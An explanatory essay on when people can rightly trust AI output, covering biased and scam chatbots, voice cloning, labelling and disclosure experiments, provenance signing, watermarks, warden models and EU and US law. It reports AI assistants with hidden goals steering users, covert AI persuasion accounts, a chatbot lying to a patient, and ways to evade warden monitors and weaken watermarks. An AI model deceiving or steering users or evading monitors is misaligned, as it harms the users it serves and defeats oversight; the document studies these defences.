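In the first case, a woman asks a hospital's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. It tells her to avoid the combination until she has spoken to a pharmacist. Independent testers have found this version of the chatbot accurate on questions about drug interactions, the hospital has published their results, and the advice is right. She meets every relevant condition, so it is appropriate for her to believe the answer.

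Her doctor may need more than a correct verdict, because a doctor who has to adjust the treatment needs to know why the combination is risky. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that medical AI systems, though often very accurate, can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high because the systems are opaque.

In the second case, she gets the same true answer from a system whose owner sells a rival painkiller. Suppose she starts with even odds that ibuprofen is unsuitable for her, and an honest system warns 95% of people for whom it is unsuitable and 5% of the others. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and should raise her probability to 95%. If the owner has adjusted the system to warn 60% of people who could safely take ibuprofen, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the probability to 61%. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance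 the owner has done this, her probability should be about 90%.

The profit motive therefore does not make the answer worthless, and testing the same version on questions about painkillers could remove most of the doubt. A statement against the owner's interest, such as telling her that ibuprofen was fine, would be stronger evidence because the owner's motive would give her no reason to discount it.

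The third case resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A driver passes through a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have looked at a fake. Similarly, a man with a visa question might find 100 identical-looking bots on a forum, 99 of them run by scammers, and happen to ask the genuine one.

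His belief is true, and this bot is reliable, but the belief is not "safe", meaning he could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Nikolaj Pedersen argued at the UC Irvine conference that many true beliefs people get from AI are not knowledge for this reason. Pedersen's evidence comes from image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes to its pixels that no human would notice.

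Some philosophers think the driver does know, since he saw a real barn in good light. The man on the forum has a weaker claim to knowledge, because the bot's message gave him no comparable contact with the fact. If he had instead followed a link from the immigration office's website, he could not easily have reached one of the scammers' bots, and the same answer could have given him knowledge.

In the fourth case, a father gets a call in his daughter's voice telling him that her train is cancelled. The caller is a stranger using a clone of her voice, but the train is in fact cancelled. The father accepts the message only because he thinks his daughter is speaking, and the stranger could have told him anything, so his belief is true by luck. On the assurance view, he also lacks the assurance he thinks he has, since his daughter has promised him nothing.

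The cloned voice alone does not undermine the father's belief. If his daughter had lost her voice after an operation and typed the message into a program that spoke it in a copy of her old voice, she would still be the one telling him, as the brother is in Freiman's example of a phone reading out his text. Her father could then believe her as he always has.

### Blaming the hearer

The father did nothing wrong in believing the stranger if the voice was convincing and he had no reason for suspicion. Philosophers can deny that he knows the train is cancelled and still not criticise him for believing it. Conversely, someone who relies on the first bot they find for a drug dose, and happens to get the right one, has a true belief but has been reckless.

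The care a hearer owes depends on the stakes, how hard it is to check and what they could have known about the risk. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had a professional duty to verify his cases, and he could have searched a legal database in minutes instead of asking the chatbot that had made the error. A parent frightened by a crying voice on the phone has much less time and no training in checking claims.

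Blaming hearers too readily also lets others escape responsibility. A company that steers its chatbot has wronged the people it misleads, even if some of them could have noticed the deception. Freiman notes that many people contribute to a chatbot's output, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a falsehood. That difficulty is a reason to trace their contributions rather than leave the user with all the blame.

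### What a good record can support

People can come to trust a system they do not understand by seeing that it is usually right. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) describes a dispute over whether such trust is justified. Baron holds that a sound record of past reliability can justify trusting an AI system that nobody can explain, while Fan replies that this opacity disqualifies it. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. The use of medicines supports this view, since doctors relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

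A track record can support precise conclusions. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 1%. That estimate applies to the next question only if the question comes from the same range and the system has not changed. Aspirin meets the second condition because its chemistry stays the same and no one can instruct it to work differently on certain patients.

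The owner of a chatbot can make it answer truthfully on most subjects and falsely on a few. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns the owner's own products, and the system answers all of those falsely and everything else correctly. It is 99.9% accurate overall, and a random test of 300 questions has a 74% chance of including none of the false answers. A user who trusts the system about painkillers because it has been right about history and recipes is relying on weak evidence.

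A long record of accurate answers justifies believing the same version of an AI system on similar questions where nobody gains from a false answer. The record gives much weaker support after an update, on a new subject, or where the system's owner has something to sell or a candidate to promote. Tests can extend the record to these cases if the testers ask many relevant questions, repeat them after each change, and use accounts the system cannot distinguish from ordinary users'.

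*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a stage of trust in which people stop assessing a source because it has proved reliable in the past. This saves a great deal of effort when the system stays the same. But if the owner can steer the system's output, this stage is also the best time to start manipulating users, because those who trust it most have stopped looking for errors.

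## What reduces the harm: disclosure, provenance, model safeguards and law

People who have stopped checking a chatbot for errors may start again if something reminds them that they are dealing with AI. The simplest reminder, and the one lawmakers have favoured, is a label identifying a message as AI-generated.

### Labelling AI messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about who wrote it.

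The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.0 point less than those with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

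Earlier research had found that people rate AI sources lower. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which learning that AI had written some advice led people to rate its source as less competent, but left them just as willing to use the advice. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. These results are compatible with the later finding, because someone can think less of an author and still be persuaded by what the author wrote.

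A label disclosing that AI wrote a message should matter much more when the claim depends on trust in the speaker. An argument can persuade without that trust. If a message cites a trial in which a drug halved deaths, readers who believe the trial took place will draw the same conclusion whoever summarised it. But "I took this drug and it nearly killed me" is worthless as evidence once the reader knows that a program wrote it.

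Gallegos and colleagues tested AI labels on messages that relied on evidence and expert endorsement, after correcting the factual errors. Labels have the least to add to such messages, and the researchers expect a larger effect on more personal ones. A label on the Zurich team's Reddit comments would have shown readers at once that the rape victim was invented, even if the arguments accompanying her story had stayed just as persuasive.

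### Disclosing the aim

People who use a chatbot usually know that it is a machine but may not know what its operator wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the effects of disclosing each of these facts in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. All talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
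|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of each group, including the group that saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label alone gave them almost no new information. The fuller disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuasion and its instructions to hide its goal. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The instructions to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself.

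A general warning can reduce AI persuasion without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short text explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the shift in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable further effect.

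Trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But this result does not show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Both experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on either side, and neither compared true claims with false ones. If the same warning halved the effect of a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories, the harm would be as large as the benefit elsewhere. General warnings about deepfakes have already done similar harm by making people doubt genuine videos.

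Even disclosing a commercial motive can fail to protect people. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering. A one-word label may not be enough to make people ask what the chatbot has left out.

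Disclosure also depends on operators being honest about their aims, and they have good reason not to be. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a campaign's instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

### What a missing label implies

Labels also change how people read unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings. AI labels could similarly lead readers to assume that unlabelled posts were made by humans.

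Suppose a site has 1,000 posts. People wrote 500 of them without AI, honest users generated 400 with AI, and dishonest users generated 100 with AI. If only the honest users label their AI posts, 600 posts have no label. An unlabelled post has an 83% chance of being written by a person, compared with 50% for all posts. But it also has a 17% chance of being AI output from a dishonest user, compared with 10% for all posts. Both chances are higher because the unlabelled group excludes the honest users' AI posts.

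### Signed records

Instead of asking dishonest people to label fakes, honest people can sign what is genuine. The main standard for doing so comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. The camera writes a record, called a manifest, with details such as the device and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered even one pixel, and adds it to the record.
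3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate from an outside authority identifies the key's owner.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record, which describes the changes and refers back to the camera's record. An AI image generator can likewise sign a record that AI made the picture.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

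A valid provenance record proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture shows what its caption claims, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake on a screen. The signing process can also have flaws. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its models after a user got the camera to sign an image that it had not taken.

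A picture's provenance record is easy to lose. A screenshot does not copy it, and many sites remove it when users upload a file. The picture then looks the same as one that never had a record, so viewers should not treat a missing record as a sign of fakery as long as most genuine pictures have none. Publishers can keep a copy of the record elsewhere and find it again by matching the image, but this helps only with pictures they have registered.

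Signing could help a tenant whose only evidence against her landlord is a clip on her phone. The phone's signature would be evidence that software had not generated the clip afterwards, but she would still have to show that the clip does not mislead about what happened before and after it.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so a copy can keep it even after losing its metadata. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a method for text. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random division of the vocabulary into two groups, and the model favours one of them. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured groups.

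If the watermark favours half the vocabulary, 200 words of ordinary writing will include about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word message with 13 favoured words has the same proportion, but 13% of ordinary messages of that length would have at least that many. A watermark can therefore identify a long article much more reliably than a short comment.

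Rewriting also weakens the pattern. If another program replaces 80% of the words in the 200-word text without regard to the key, the expected number of favoured words falls from 130 to 106, and more than a fifth of ordinary texts would contain at least that many. Image watermarks change the pixels too slightly for people to notice. They can survive some cropping and compression, though a determined forger can often damage them.

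Developers have begun to mark text in response to European law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has described how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. The mark shows that a particular system probably produced the text, but not whether the text is true.

A missing watermark is very weak evidence that content is genuine, because a forger can choose a model that adds none. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually turn the watermark off. Forgers may also be able to add a watermark to a genuine photograph, which would help a guilty politician dismiss it as AI-generated. A signed record from the camera would then be useful evidence that the photograph is real.

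### Checking through a second channel

A person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring back on a number they already have. A caller who has copied a relative's voice still can't answer the relative's phone without controlling that phone or its number. The employee at Arup discovered the fraud this way, but only after sending the money.

Calling the relative back can restore most of the trust that voice cloning took away. The man whose relative seemed to phone for money was left with odds of 1.5 to 20, or a 7% probability, that the call was genuine. Suppose that a relative in real trouble would answer his return call and confirm the story 80% of the time, and that 1% of impostors have taken over the relative's number and could also confirm it. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 80, which raises the probability to 86%. If the real relative answers and knows nothing about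 the first call, the man knows it was fake.

When someone calls a relative to check a suspicious message, the phone number has to come from somewhere other than that message, since a scammer will supply a false one. Scammers also try to prevent this check, for example by claiming that the relative's phone is broken. A family password avoids this problem, as long as nobody has shared it outside the family or written it in a message the scammer can read.

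Companies can require a return call before any large payment. This rule could have stopped the Arup fraud, because it applies no matter how convincing the faces on a call are. Support for such checks comes mainly from reasoning about how they work, since nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of how many cloned-voice frauds they stop.

### A second model that warns the user

Calling back can expose an impostor, but it does not help someone whose AI assistant is genuine but has a hidden goal. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a second AI model that watched the conversation. This "warden" could privately advise the user after each message but could not block or change what the assistant wrote.

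The 120 participants each made four decisions with an assistant's help, such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Participants made the decision that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, where it could be due to chance.

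Unlike the studies of written warnings, this experiment also measured the harm a warden does when the assistant is honest. The share of people who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points when they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. Some of the other changes did little harm. For instance, people who refused an assistant access to a whole folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

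Whether a warden improves decisions overall depends on how many assistants are dishonest. If a share *p* of them have hidden goals, the warden prevents 35.0*p* bad decisions per 100 conversations and spoils 8.6(1 − *p*) good ones. If *p* is below about 20%, as it probably is for the assistants most people use, this warden would spoil more decisions than it saved. It could still be worthwhile for large investments, where one bad decision does far more harm than several overcautious ones, or when the user already has reason to suspect the assistant.

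The warden was a weaker model than the assistant it monitored. In simulations with AI models in place of users, even much weaker wardens cut the success rate of hidden goals by an average of 21 percentage points, which is encouraging for people who want protection from the strongest commercial models. But an operator could test messages on a popular warden beforehand and send only those it doesn't flag. Users also have to trust whoever runs the warden.

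In an experiment with 150 participants, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a browser tool in which an animated dog warns users about flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other manipulative behaviour by an AI. Without the tool, participants followed the AI's manipulative recommendations in 71.7% of decisions, compared with 53.7% when the dog gave warnings during the conversation. When users had to write a response to each warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, though with about 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed one.

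People hardly ever flagged the manipulative messages, and four in five never did. The timely warnings changed their decisions but did not lead them to report more manipulation. Of the tactics used, they flagged flattery least often and complied with it most. Testing whether people can spot manipulation may therefore be a poor way to judge whether a defence protects them.

### Developers' safety frameworks

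Developers can act before any user sees a message. For example, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less misleading about conspiracy theories. Large developers also publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion.

In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework that listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" persuasion risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.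 It chose to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI no longer even listed persuasion among the risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

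By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in ways that could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to judge that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It also recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to have defences.

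OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to comply with an EU code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, the only one on the list without levels that would trigger action. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with such risks better than testing it beforehand.

OpenAI has a point, since a test before release cannot show how many people a manipulative operator will reach. Testing can also produce figures that are hard to use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an "attitude reversal" test in which six leading models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. These results barely separate the models and do not show which would do serious harm.

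However, a company cannot monitor an open model that someone has downloaded, and it is unlikely to report itself for slanting its own assistant. Tests before release could at least measure how readily a model will mislead people when an operator instructs it to, which varied greatly among the models in the conspiracy experiments.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines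 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban clearly covers an AI that wins a lonely person's trust and then takes their savings. It is poorly suited to political persuasion, because a regulator would struggle to show that shifting opinion on taxation by a few points did significant harm. It would also not cover the chatbot that invented a father's death to get a man with chest pains to see a doctor, because the lie helped him. Proving that one person would have decided differently without the manipulation is nearly impossible, but a company's own experiments on its users could show the average effect.

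An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it delays some important duties and adds to the list of banned practices. The transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, "unless this is obvious", as FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts it.
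- Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).
- Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

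The European Commission adopted guidelines on these duties in July. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require disclosure from the secret AI accounts on Reddit. It would also stop a bank from ordering its chatbot to deny being an AI to customers who could not tell. It does much less to limit persuasion by AI that is openly labelled. The campaign chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment persuaded people just as much when it carried the kind of label the EU has designed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*,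 also doubts that transparency alone can deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

### American rules on bots and cloned voices

The United States has no general equivalent of either article. A California law in force since 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A person who clearly discloses that they are using a bot does not break the law. The law probably would not have covered the Zurich accounts even in California, because they were not used to sell anything or to try to influence an election.

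Other state laws are narrower. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human.

The main federal law on phone calls, passed in 1991, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A month earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under a separate rule against faking caller identification, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges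 in 2025. The Supreme Court has since held that trial courts do not have to follow the commission's interpretation of the 1991 law.

The Federal Trade Commission banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies in 2024 and proposed extending the ban to individuals. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of the same year gives people rights over the use of their own voice. This helps a singer whose voice someone has copied, but anyone the copy deceives has to rely on ordinary fraud law.

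| Practice | EU ban on manipulation | EU transparency duties | American rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer phones in a relative's cloned voice | Covered | Disclosure required | Fraud law, and usually the rules on artificial voices |
| Secret AI accounts argue on a forum | Only if significant harm is likely | Disclosure required | California's bot law, if the aim is a sale or a vote |
| A campaign's chatbot openly argues with selected true facts | Probably not covered | Met by an AI label | No general rule |
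| A company slants its popular assistant | Only if significant harm is likely | Met by an AI label | Consumer law, if it hides advertising |

The rules are formally strongest against fraud, which was already illegal. A gang willing to steal will not label its calls, and investigators may be unable to reach it abroad. Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked can still hinder the gang by binding the companies that supply voice-cloning tools and the platforms that carry the results. A company with customers and assets in Europe is much easier to punish than a gang, but it can comply with Article 50 while offering a slanted assistant, as long as the assistant identifies itself as an AI.
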